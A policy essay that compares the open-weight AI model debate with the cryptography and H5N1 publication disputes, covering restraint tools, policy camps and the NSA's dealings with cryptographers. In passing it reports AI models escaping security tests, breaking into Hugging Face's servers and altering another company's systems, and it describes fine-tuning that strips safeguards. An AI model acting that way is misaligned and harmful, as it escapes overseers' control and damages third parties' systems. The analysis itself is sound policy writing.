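# Lessons from the Cryptography and H5N1 Publication Fights for Open-Weight AI Models

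## Open-weight models and the ways a state can restrain publication

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and modify. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers, and anyone with those numbers and enough computing power can run the model. Governments, developers and researchers disagree over whether companies should be free to publish the weights of their most capable models, and they often cite two older disputes. One was about cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, and began in the United States in the 1970s. The other was about two scientific papers on H5N1 bird flu, in 2011 and 2012.

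### What a downloader can do

Most people use AI through a hosted model, which stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud company. The user sends a request over the internet and gets an answer back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes a scale of access, from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to models released with their weights, training data and code. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, or train it further on their own examples, but the company still runs the resulting model and can monitor what happens to it.

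People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Most developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without them.

Even so, the weights alone let a downloader do many things that a customer of a hosted model can't. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, so patient records never leave the building. A safety researcher can examine the model's internal workings, which a programming interface does not show. A small team can adapt the model to a language that its developer had no commercial reason to support, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars that training a leading model costs.

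The same freedom allows harmful changes. Developers surround hosted models with filters that screen requests and answers, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call these filters trivial to disable for anyone who holds the model. Refusals trained into the model itself are harder to remove, but further training can undo those too. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. An altered copy can then circulate like any other file, so many people may use one person's work.

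Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that after releasing a model, a developer cannot monitor its use, spot patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. The admission carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open models itself. Licence terms are a weak substitute for this oversight. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose licence forbade military use of its models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

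A file of model weights does nothing on its own. Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and some expertise, and Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger from misuse of frontier models comes mostly from well-resourced actors. That seems right, but people can rent computers in the cloud, so the barrier is lower than the price of the hardware suggests.

### Why nobody can recall a release

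In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year, it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face now download more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If someone found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it could not force them to.

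Tse and colleagues describe open-weight releases as "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but can never close it again. Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub can partly remedy this by taking a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But a determined user needs only one copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere.

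Any check on a model's dangers has to come before its release. Assessors often ask about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. The measure is sensible, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can together produce a large increase.

Like released model weights, a published scientific paper can't be fully recalled once readers have copies. This is largely why people who argue about weights cite the cryptography and H5N1 disputes.

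### The two earlier disputes

Until the 1970s, advanced cryptography in the United States was largely confined to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects US government communications. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes what happened when universities and companies took up the subject. The NSA wanted to keep strong new techniques, and later the software that used them, from foreign governments and others whose messages it hoped to read. Most of those it wanted to restrain were American academics and firms.

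The bird flu dispute began after two research teams studied how H5N1 might come to spread between mammals. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government but cannot give orders, asked the teams and their journals to omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It wanted to keep those details from people who might use them to do harm, while still letting health officials and scientists with a real need see them.

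Biologists call such work dual-use research because its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Cryptography is dual-use too, since the same cipher can protect a bank or a spy. The H5N1 experiments were also gain-of-function research. Broadly, that term covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, including much of ordinary biology, but in this dispute it means experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

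### The tools of restraint

American officials have six main tools for preventing publication. Most of them do not apply to a private person who works with private money.

Classification is the most familiar way a state can restrain publication, and it is narrower than many people assume. Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or otherwise controls it. Cryptology is an eligible subject, but basic scientific research can't be classified unless it clearly relates to national security. The order also covers contractors and grantees. If they produce something that seems to need classifying, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Anyone under the order who leaks classified information faces sanctions such as reprimand, removal or loss of access. Disclosing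 classified information about the cryptographic systems of the United States or a foreign government is also a crime under the U.S. Code, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, data on making them are secret from the moment they exist, even if a professor with no government funding worked them out. The National Research Council calls such data "born classified". A court applied these rules when it ordered the magazine *The Progressive* not to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the article drew on public sources. The court lifted its order after a newspaper printed similar information. Such an order is a prior restraint, meaning a government order or licence rule that stops a publication in advance, whereas an ordinary criminal law punishes the publisher afterwards.

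A secrecy order works through the patent office. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the Commissioner of Patents shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency head thinks publication would harm national security, the Commissioner must order the inventor to keep the invention secret, whether or not the government has a stake in it. An order lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. The inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and may claim compensation. An inventor who publishes anyway can lose the patent and any claim against the government, and under the U.S. Code's *Title 35* can also be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. Secrecy orders apply only to inventions in patent applications, so a mathematician who never files one cannot receive an order.

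Export control reaches furthest, because it applies to private people regardless of who funds their work. Sending listed goods, software or know-how to foreigners requires a government licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main set of rules, and its *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) counts the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. An engineer in Ohio may therefore need a licence to explain a controlled process to a Canadian colleague. Officials have applied the same reasoning to open scientific meetings, where foreigners may be in the audience. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

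The export control rules deliberately include a large exemption for published material. According to the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the text of the rules as of August 2026, they don't cover unclassified technology and software that is available to the public without restriction, whether in a library, at an open conference or on a website. They also don't cover manuscripts submitted to journals. For most material, publication therefore ends the control rather than violating it, which is odd for a tool of restraint. The rules do still cover certain published encryption software.

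The remaining tools depend on consent. A condition on a research grant binds whoever accepts the grant, and may require a university to show papers to the funding agency before submitting them for publication. Researchers who ignore the condition risk losing their funding. Universities have fought such clauses, and the National Academy of Sciences recommended limits on them in 1982.

Under voluntary prepublication review, a government asks to see a paper or model before its release, but no contract requires anyone to share it. The NSA began such a scheme for cryptography papers in 1980. A June 2026 executive order similarly encourages AI developers to give the government and some infrastructure operators 30 days of access before a release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

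Under redaction with selective access, which the NSABB had in mind for the flu papers, researchers publish without the sensitive details, and approved readers get the full version on conditions. The nearest equivalent for AI models is to let only approved people run or fine-tune a model, or to widen access in stages. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of a 2024 report from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, lists both among the possible restrictions on weights.

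| Tool | Whom it binds | When it applies | What follows if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Officials, contractors and grantees; for secrets about codes, anyone | Once an authorised official classifies the information | Reprimand, removal or loss of access; prison for some disclosures |
| Secrecy order | The patent applicant and anyone else who knows of the order | After a patent application, before the patent | Loss of the patent; up to $10,000 and two years in prison |
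| Export control | Anyone passing listed items or know-how to foreigners | Before the transfer, at home or abroad | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| Grant condition | Whoever accepts the money | From the start of the grant | Loss of funding |
| Voluntary review | Nobody | Before submission or release | No legal penalty |
| Redaction with selective access | Authors and editors who agree; readers who accept the conditions | At publication | Usually loss of access; otherwise whatever the agreement provides |

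### Ideas, instructions and products

The tools differ in whom they bind and in what they can withhold, which may be an idea, instructions or a product. An idea is the knowledge that something is possible, for instance that two strangers can set up a secret code over a line that everyone can hear. Instructions, such as a method in a paper or source code (the human-readable form of a program), let a competent person do it. A product, such as an encryption program, does the job for people who don't understand how it works. In the flu case, the idea was that H5N1 could come to spread between mammals, the instructions were in the methods sections, and the product was a virus in a laboratory freezer. Redaction withholds the instructions but still releases the idea.

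Export law already draws lines of this sort, though not very consistently. Showing source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but handing over object code, the version that a machine runs, is not. The rules for guns are instead stricter about the machine-ready form. Most published know-how is free of control, but an internet file that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to produce a firearm remains controlled under the export rules in the eCFR, apparently because turning the file into a gun takes so little skill.

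People disagree about how to classify model weights. They look most like a product, since someone can download and use them without knowing how they were trained, and reading them teaches a person almost nothing about how to make another model. But they are also a file of numbers that is easy to copy and that a computer has to interpret, which makes them look more like code. In comments to the NTIA, the Abundance Institute compared weights to object code and Mozilla compared them to source code, and both thought that publishing them might count as protected speech. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has denied that there is any general right to distribute them. The comparison with a product is better for most purposes, but unlike an encryption program, which only encrypts, a capable model can also explain things, so releasing its weights may release instructions that the developer never wrote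 down and may not know are there.

Regulators have not settled the matter either. A 2025 US export rule controlled the weights of some powerful models and exempted those already open to the public, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. In June 2026 another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), still considered it an open question whether the Commerce Department now regards AI models themselves as controlled technology.

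## Three views on what the two fights teach

Officials and lawyers have not agreed on what model weights are, so people who argue about publishing them compare them to whichever older case seems closest. Those who think of weights as code tend to cite encryption and conclude that restrictions fail and mostly burden the people who obey them. Those who think of a powerful model as something like a dangerous experiment want someone to review the riskiest releases before publication, as the NSABB tried to do with the flu papers. Others think both comparisons are misleading, because weights are a working product that a few companies build at great expense. They would apply controls at some point other than publication.

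### Restriction fails and burdens those who obey it

American technology companies made this case loudly in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and this set off the campaign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some policymakers in Washington were considering measures that could have effectively banned Chinese open models. On July 22, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies objected in a letter that denying American startups such models would "function as a tax on intelligence". JP Schnapper-Casteras quotes the letter in an essay for the Atlantic Council and adds that nearly half the founders who answered a survey used open-weight models in their products.

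*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter from larger companies, followed two days later. Nvidia's copy has 25 signatories, while Microsoft's later copy has about 270, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI. The lobbying continued in early December, when the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

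The argument is that a rule stopping one supplier doesn't remove a capability people can get from somebody else. Researchers publish, and competitors rebuild what they cannot buy. A security practitioner writing for ISACA, a professional association, recalls the years American officials spent trying to keep strong encryption inside the country and concludes that "you can't create export controls on mathematics". In *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Schiffer (2026) similarly concludes that export controls can no longer settle which country leads in AI.

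*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes a recent test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security holes in software, and gave only a few organisations access. Within weeks two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same software by running many older open-weight models side by side. Aisle likened this approach to "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere". R Street concludes that Anthropic had controlled access to the model but not to the capability.

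This is good evidence about software flaws, where many cheap attempts can substitute for one brilliant one, but it may not apply to tasks where they can't. It is also awkward for defenders of open models, because the models that Vidoc and Aisle used were just as available to attackers. R Street itself reports that hackers on Russian-language forums discussed stripping the safeguards from GLM 5.2, another Chinese open-weight model.

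On this view, restrictions also burden the wrong people. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, draws the parallel with encryption most directly in *America Should Out-Open China*. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted messages while letting officials decrypt them. Coin Center argues that criminals and hostile states would never have chosen to use it, so only law-abiding people would have had the weaker protection.

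Coin Center sees the same pattern in an incident from 2026. An OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked the attack data, so the staff finished the investigation with GLM 5.2 on their own machines. Coin Center calls safety rules that bind only defenders "friendly fire". But the Clipper Chip was a weakened product, not a proposed limit on what others could publish, so it resembles a hosted model with clumsy filters more than a ban on releasing weights.

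Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, offers a closer precedent. In 2013 the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to their list. The wording was so broad that it covered people who report security flaws or respond to attacks. Moussouris served on the American expert group that spent years renegotiating the text before it won exemptions for defensive work. In June 2026 she wrote, "We can't export control our way to cyber resilience". She was objecting to limits on hosted models, but the drafting problem would be the same for weights, since any description of an attacker's tool is likely to fit a defender's too.

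The industry signatories go further and claim that openness itself makes AI safer. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They add that many people can examine an open model, find its faults and develop safeguards. They draw this lesson from open-source software rather than from encryption.

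Openness plainly helps research on how models work, but the comparison with open-source code is weak evidence that it helps people fix them. A programmer who finds a mistake in open-source code can usually identify the line and send in a correction. Researchers can seldom trace a model's dangerous behaviour to particular weights, and they can't correct the copies that people have already saved.

To address misuse, these critics would "tie responsibility to conduct, not release", as Victoria Espinel, the BSA's chief executive, puts it in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026). Schnapper-Casteras, who uses the similar phrase "conduct, not code", would prosecute fraud and the theft of trade secrets, restrict prohibited buyers' access to advanced chips, and let federal agencies decline to buy models they distrust. He notes that Washington considered prohibiting both strong encryption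 and Bitcoin but never banned either outright. An essay for Brookings adds that bans invite retaliation from other countries and weaken the incentive to innovate.

Punishing conduct is a sensible rule for fraud and most computer crimes. It works less well for a pandemic, because the damage is done by the time prosecutors have a case, and the culprit may be dead or out of reach. Financial interests also matter. Nvidia sells chips that run other companies' models, and Schnapper-Casteras is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI. None of this refutes their position, but the 270 signatures are less impressive if many signatories would lose from the opposite policy.

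### Some releases need a check first

Hardly anyone who wants review before release wants to ban open models. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls a ban "a terrible idea" in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He objects that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that reached the internet during a security test, because an outside tester had set up the test wrongly, and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt that version from the tests the hosted one has to pass. If only one of the two could be reviewed, it should be the open-weight version, because Meta can't recall the weights after publishing them.

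The case for review depends on how dangerous a model could be, as well as on the permanence of a release. The evidence of danger usually comes from biology. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their advanced models showed biological expertise that frequently exceeded that of human experts. Those models were hosted, but open models have tended to catch up with hosted ones. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had already argued that publishing some highly capable models of the near future might carry "sufficiently extreme risks to outweigh the benefits", in a passage that CSET, a Georgetown research centre, quotes.

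People who favour review also think that proof of harm will come too late to be useful. Özcan and colleagues accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model, but warn that "waiting for clear evidence of harm before acting could be a costly mistake". Without advance testing, they argue, people might learn that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone had misused it. They add that users who fine-tune a model for an innocent purpose can accidentally weaken its safety training, and that standard tests often miss the change.

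Each developer currently decides for itself whether a model is safe to release. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company may withhold a model it considers too dangerous while another publishes a near equivalent after minimal testing. The careful company then gives up users without any benefit to the public. Outsiders also have no way to check whether either company followed its own safety policy. A common review would at least apply the same standard to both.

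All of this is close to the NSABB's position in 2011. The board objected only to particular details, without waiting for someone to misuse them. A developer that submitted its most capable model for testing and published its other models freely would follow the same pattern.

MacCarthy argues from other precedents because his main concern is enforcement. He reasons that a review is ineffective unless the government can ban a model that fails it. The journalist Tony Peng objects that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy answers that people say the same of gun laws, and that governments also outlaw copyright infringement and child sexual abuse material even though some offenders ignore the law. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on the computers of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and an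 American law can cover all of those companies. Some people would still share a banned model illegally, but ordinary firms would avoid it.

The gun comparison makes the policy look somewhat better than it is, since guns, unlike model weights, can't be copied for free. Model size strengthens the argument about clouds. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. Even at one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive but is far too large for an ordinary computer to run. Somebody with a saved copy would still need a data centre, though not necessarily an American one. MacCarthy concedes that foreign data centres are the real gap, and hopes that cooperation with China can close it.

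MacCarthy is less convincing on the objection that users can strip out safeguards after the review. Andrew Yoon, research director at the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer was any good. He replies that people can also get round the safeguards of closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. They can, but the company behind a closed model can notice and cut the customer off. A better reply would be that reviewers should assume the safeguards will be removed and test the model without them.

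People can worry about biological risks without trusting regulators. Bloomfield and colleagues take the biological capabilities of AI models seriously, yet argue that the export rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be making them more likely. Anyone who wants a review has to show that the people running it will do better than the regulators behind those rules.

### Neither precedent fits

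Model weights are closer to a finished product than to the instructions in a scientific paper, and this difference matters for almost every way of restricting publication. Weights are also far less predictable than an encryption program.

| | Scientific paper | Encryption program | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | An explanation and a method | A tool for one job | A tool for many jobs, some of them unknown to its developer |
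| What it takes to use | Training, and often a laboratory | An ordinary computer | Computing power, and a great deal of it for the largest models |
| Removing the dangerous part | An editor can cut the text | Possible only by weakening the encryption | No dependable method yet |
| Making another one independently | Repeating the research | Skilled programmers | Chips, data, specialists and, for a leading model, hundreds of millions of dollars |

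Model weights are harder to review than a flu paper. An expert can read the paper, mark the sensitive sentences and ask the authors to cut them. Weights contain no sentences to cut. The model generates text only when a user prompts it, so a reviewer has to run it and ask it questions, and will find only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, worked with a specialist in arms export rules to see whether publicly available models could generate information that those rules would probably control. Its account in Just Security describes the concern as more than hypothetical.

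The lack of a reliable way to redact a model is just as serious, because redaction was the compromise the NSABB proposed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mentions early research on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. If these methods mature, developers may be able to redact a model much as an editor redacts a manuscript. For now, they mostly have to choose between publishing a whole model and publishing a less capable one.

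Another difference makes control easier. Even published weights don't show a rival how to train an equivalent model, because they leave out the training inputs and logic. An article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP calls these "arguably the true source code". Withholding weights could therefore delay the spread of a capability for longer than withholding a paper would.

However, developers can take a shortcut called distillation, in which they train one model on the outputs of another. This costs much less than training from scratch, and Amodei says it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Distillation also works on hosted models, so keeping the weights secret does not prevent it.

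In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, accepts that developers lose control once they publish. But he argues that export controls can still work, "only at the right chokepoints", meaning places where many users depend on a few suppliers.

AI has several possible points of control. Training a leading model takes large numbers of advanced chips, and running one takes a data centre. Companies that host models can also check who is using them and what they ask for. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favours light regulation, thinks Washington gives too much attention to chips and too little to the points where people use AI, such as cloud services, identity checks and monitoring tools. The encryption precedent is a poor guide here. In a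 blog post otherwise sympathetic to the parallel, the security vendor Corgea concedes that "a model isn't public math", because a company that serves a model to customers can cut them off. The company largely loses that control once it publishes the weights.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that "any single point of control will be circumvented". Engineers learn to do more with fewer chips, regulators fail to enforce the rules, and smugglers supply a growing grey market. The paper proposes several layers of control, including limits on the computing power available for training and controls on access to running models. Adding layers is a reasonable response to circumvention, but it also inconveniences more legitimate users, which was the complaint critics made about the encryption rules.

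The premise that few companies can build such models also needs qualifying, because it is true only of the largest models. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most popular were about 400 times larger than others. Several developers of the largest models are in China, where American officials can influence the supply of chips but not the decision to publish.

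Coin Center disputes that high costs set AI apart. The internet also needed enormous investment in cables, servers and data centres, yet its core protocols stayed open. But Coin Center was answering a worry about profits, that free models would leave nobody willing to pay for the next one. Cost also matters to government control, because it limits how many organisations can build a leading model and so how many a government has to deal with.

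A blunt ban raises its own problems. In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Speed Meyers ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could carry it out, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. Schnapper-Casteras raises some hard cases, such as whether a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company that runs one on its own servers, to a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or to a model derived from a Chinese one and hosted in Europe. When the government restricts a paper, it is usually clear what has been restricted, because a paper has one text and named authors.

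Sharma also offers a different precedent in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), where she compares China's release of free models to the way the telecoms company Huawei won foreign markets: "Give the weights away, sell the stack around it, own the dependency." (The stack is the surrounding hardware and services.) If she is right, much of the danger lies in dependence on a foreign supplier and has little to do with misuse by people who download the models. The encryption and H5N1 disputes offer almost no lessons about that dependence.

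### Positions that cross these lines

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that fits no single camp. It did not sign the industry letter, and critics accused it of wanting to ban its free competitors. Amodei replied on July 27, 2026 that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued, as a critic of encryption controls might have, that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

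Amodei then asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would look for cyber and biological risks, and for alignment risks, meaning that a model might pursue aims its developer did not intend. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei does not say in the statement what should happen to a model that fails, whereas MacCarthy says the government should ban it. The omission is important because, without a consequence for failing, developers would only have to report their results.

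Amodei's main worry, though, is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. He is less worried about publication or misuse by individuals, and observes that the most dangerous model might be one that nobody publishes. He proposes controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and action against large-scale distillation, which places him with those who look for chokepoints. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and all three of its proposals would leave that business intact. But suppressing open competitors is probably not its only aim, since it argued against the ban that would do so most directly.

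OpenAI's position moved within a few days, at least in public. On July 22 Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) put both companies among the sceptics. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who said that extra scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest firms from competition. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, had suggested that open models would lead to "full AI communism". By July 27 OpenAI had signed the letter defending open models. The two positions are compatible, since one can think open models are bad for business and still oppose a ban. But the signature is weaker evidence of what OpenAI expects from open weights than a reader of the letter might suppose.

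Some writers oppose export controls on open models but support restricting access to the most dangerous ones. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, written after the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had reopened the debate, makes the familiar argument that export controls on open models would be easy to evade and would harm American innovation. It nevertheless recommends giving only vetted researchers access to the riskiest models, such as those that could help design biological weapons. Unlike export controls, which restrict access by nationality, this proposal would restrict only hazardous models, and would do so in the United States as well as abroad.

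Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) both opposes export controls and looks for better control points. It recommends dropping controls that fail, keeping a mix of open and closed models, and recognising that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. That last recommendation helps little when someone runs a model on a private machine.

China's government, which many Americans see as the champion of open weights, may also be moving toward a mixed policy. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging approach in which developers would release basic capabilities freely, submit frontier ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive models inside the country. If Beijing follows through, it would weaken a common argument against American restrictions, that Chinese developers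 will publish an equivalent anyway. It would also strengthen MacCarthy's hope that the two governments could agree on some limits.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and the older disputes provide evidence on several of them. One is whether people who make something dangerous will withhold it when a government asks, as voluntary review assumes. MacCarthy thinks the current American scheme for AI is voluntary in name only, because developers know that export controls may follow if they refuse. If so, their cooperation is weak evidence of what they would do without that threat. The answer also depends on who is asked, since a university researcher seeking credit for a discovery, a company with investors and a foreign competitor have different reasons to agree or refuse.

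Those who favour selective access must also believe that officials can agree on who needs the sensitive material, get it to them and keep it from everyone else. Flu researchers and health agencies faced that problem with a few pages of text. It is harder with a model meant only for vetted researchers, because anyone who obtained a single leaked copy would have the whole working model.

People who agree that secrets eventually get out still disagree about how long a restriction can delay a capability and what the delay is worth. Critics of restriction tend to treat a rule as a failure if foreign suppliers can match the restricted product. Supporters may be content with a year, since even a short delay has value if defenders use it to repair software or stock vaccines. A long delay has little value if nobody uses the time. The length and value of the delay also depend on foreign availability,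 the extent to which people can get the same thing from suppliers the rule doesn't reach.

Perhaps the sharpest factual disagreement is over whether a release helps defenders or attackers more. The industry signatories say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei doubts that this holds everywhere. In biology, he says, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a defence takes years at best. Both could be right, because a software company can send its users a fix in hours, but no one can vaccinate a population that fast. A rule that suits cyberattacks may therefore be wrong for pathogens, even when the same weights can help with both.

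People also disagree about when to impose controls. By the time the NSABB asked for redactions, the experiments were over and the viruses existed. A government that starts worrying about a model at release is in a similar position, because the developer has already paid for training and someone may steal the weights. People who want controls on chips or training would act earlier, as would a funding agency that refuses to pay for an experiment. But acting earlier means acting on less information, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it is trained.

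The remaining disagreements are about law. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) calls it "unclear whether AI model weights are speech", but argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections regardless. Requiring a licence to publish weights begins to look like a prior restraint if they are speech, whereas the government has much more room to regulate them if they are only a product. For hosted models, an essay for the Harvard Law Review explains that it is unsettled whether a company has exported anything when a foreigner sends a question to its American model and gets an answer.

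## Will researchers hold back when asked? The NSA and cryptography papers

During the 1970s and 1980s, the NSA asked cryptographers to hold back work they could legally publish, and it learned how many would agree. It made these polite requests only after a threatening letter, patent law and a proposed statute had failed to keep their work out of print.

### Threats and secrecy orders

In 1976 Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineering professor, and his student Whitfield Diffie published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. According to an internal NSA history, since declassified and quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), the agency regarded the technique as classified but accepted that the two men had worked without access to secret material.

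Hellman had tried to stay out of trouble by asking NSA staff which subjects he should avoid, but they would not tell him. Even a willing researcher can't hold back without knowing what the agency wants kept secret.

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that publishing and presenting such work might break arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) adds that the agency's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress scholarship. A Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

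Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but couldn't be sure that a court would agree. Hellman later recalled being told that the university would defend him, but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer also advised against letting two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a tenured professor. The students wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On October 10, 1977, they stood on the stage at Cornell while Hellman presented their work, and the government did nothing in response.

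The ideas would have been hard to withdraw by then. In August, *Scientific American* had described RSA, a public-key system devised by Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT, and 7,000 people wrote in to request the technical report. Meyer's letter kept two students from speaking at one conference, but their results came out on schedule.

The NSA had more legal power over patent applicants. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, describes the case of George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had invented a cipher device. On April 21, 1978, he received a secrecy order forbidding him to discuss the device with anyone but federal agents.

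Davida told the committee how hard the order was to obey. He first heard of it by telephone, while students waiting to see him listened. The order required him to name the people who had received his technical report, but the department secretary might already have sent it to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. He also worried about having to prove that he was not the source of a leak. The university protested, newspapers across the country took up the story, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June. Inman blamed a middle manager for trying to suppress material already in print, and then had more senior staff check such requests.

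Around the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and two other inventors in Seattle planned to sell. Inman personally approved the order. His advisers disagreed over whether the device was a threat, and he thought the agency should err on the side of national security when in doubt. Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of wanting to keep bugging people's telephones, and in October the Patent Office lifted that order too. Inman later conceded that the dispute had helped advertise the scrambler.

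Most secrecy orders cause no such trouble. In fiscal 1979 the Patent Office issued 243, and 200 of those applications had arrived with security markings, usually because they came from the government or its contractors. People who already work in secret seldom object to more secrecy, but a professor or a small business has more reason to go to the press. Some NSA staff thought the agency had overreached. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), by David Boak, a senior official who gave internal lectures on the subject, cites "past insistence on patent secrecy for trivial devices" as an example of officials claiming irreparable harm where there was little or none.

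### The dispute over research grants

The government also paid for most serious unclassified academic research on cryptography, much of it through the National Science Foundation (NSF). In April 1977 Boak and a colleague, Cecil Corry, visited the foundation and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. NSF lawyers had looked into a similar claim two years earlier and found no such law. Boak and Corry then said they would have to get such a law passed.

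Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, agreed to send the NSA grant proposals for technical comment but refused what he called secret reviews, in which the NSA would advise against a project without giving a reason. Three weeks later, the NSA's Corry thanked the NSF for agreeing to consider the security implications of its grants. Weingarten's superior told colleagues that he had made no such agreement.

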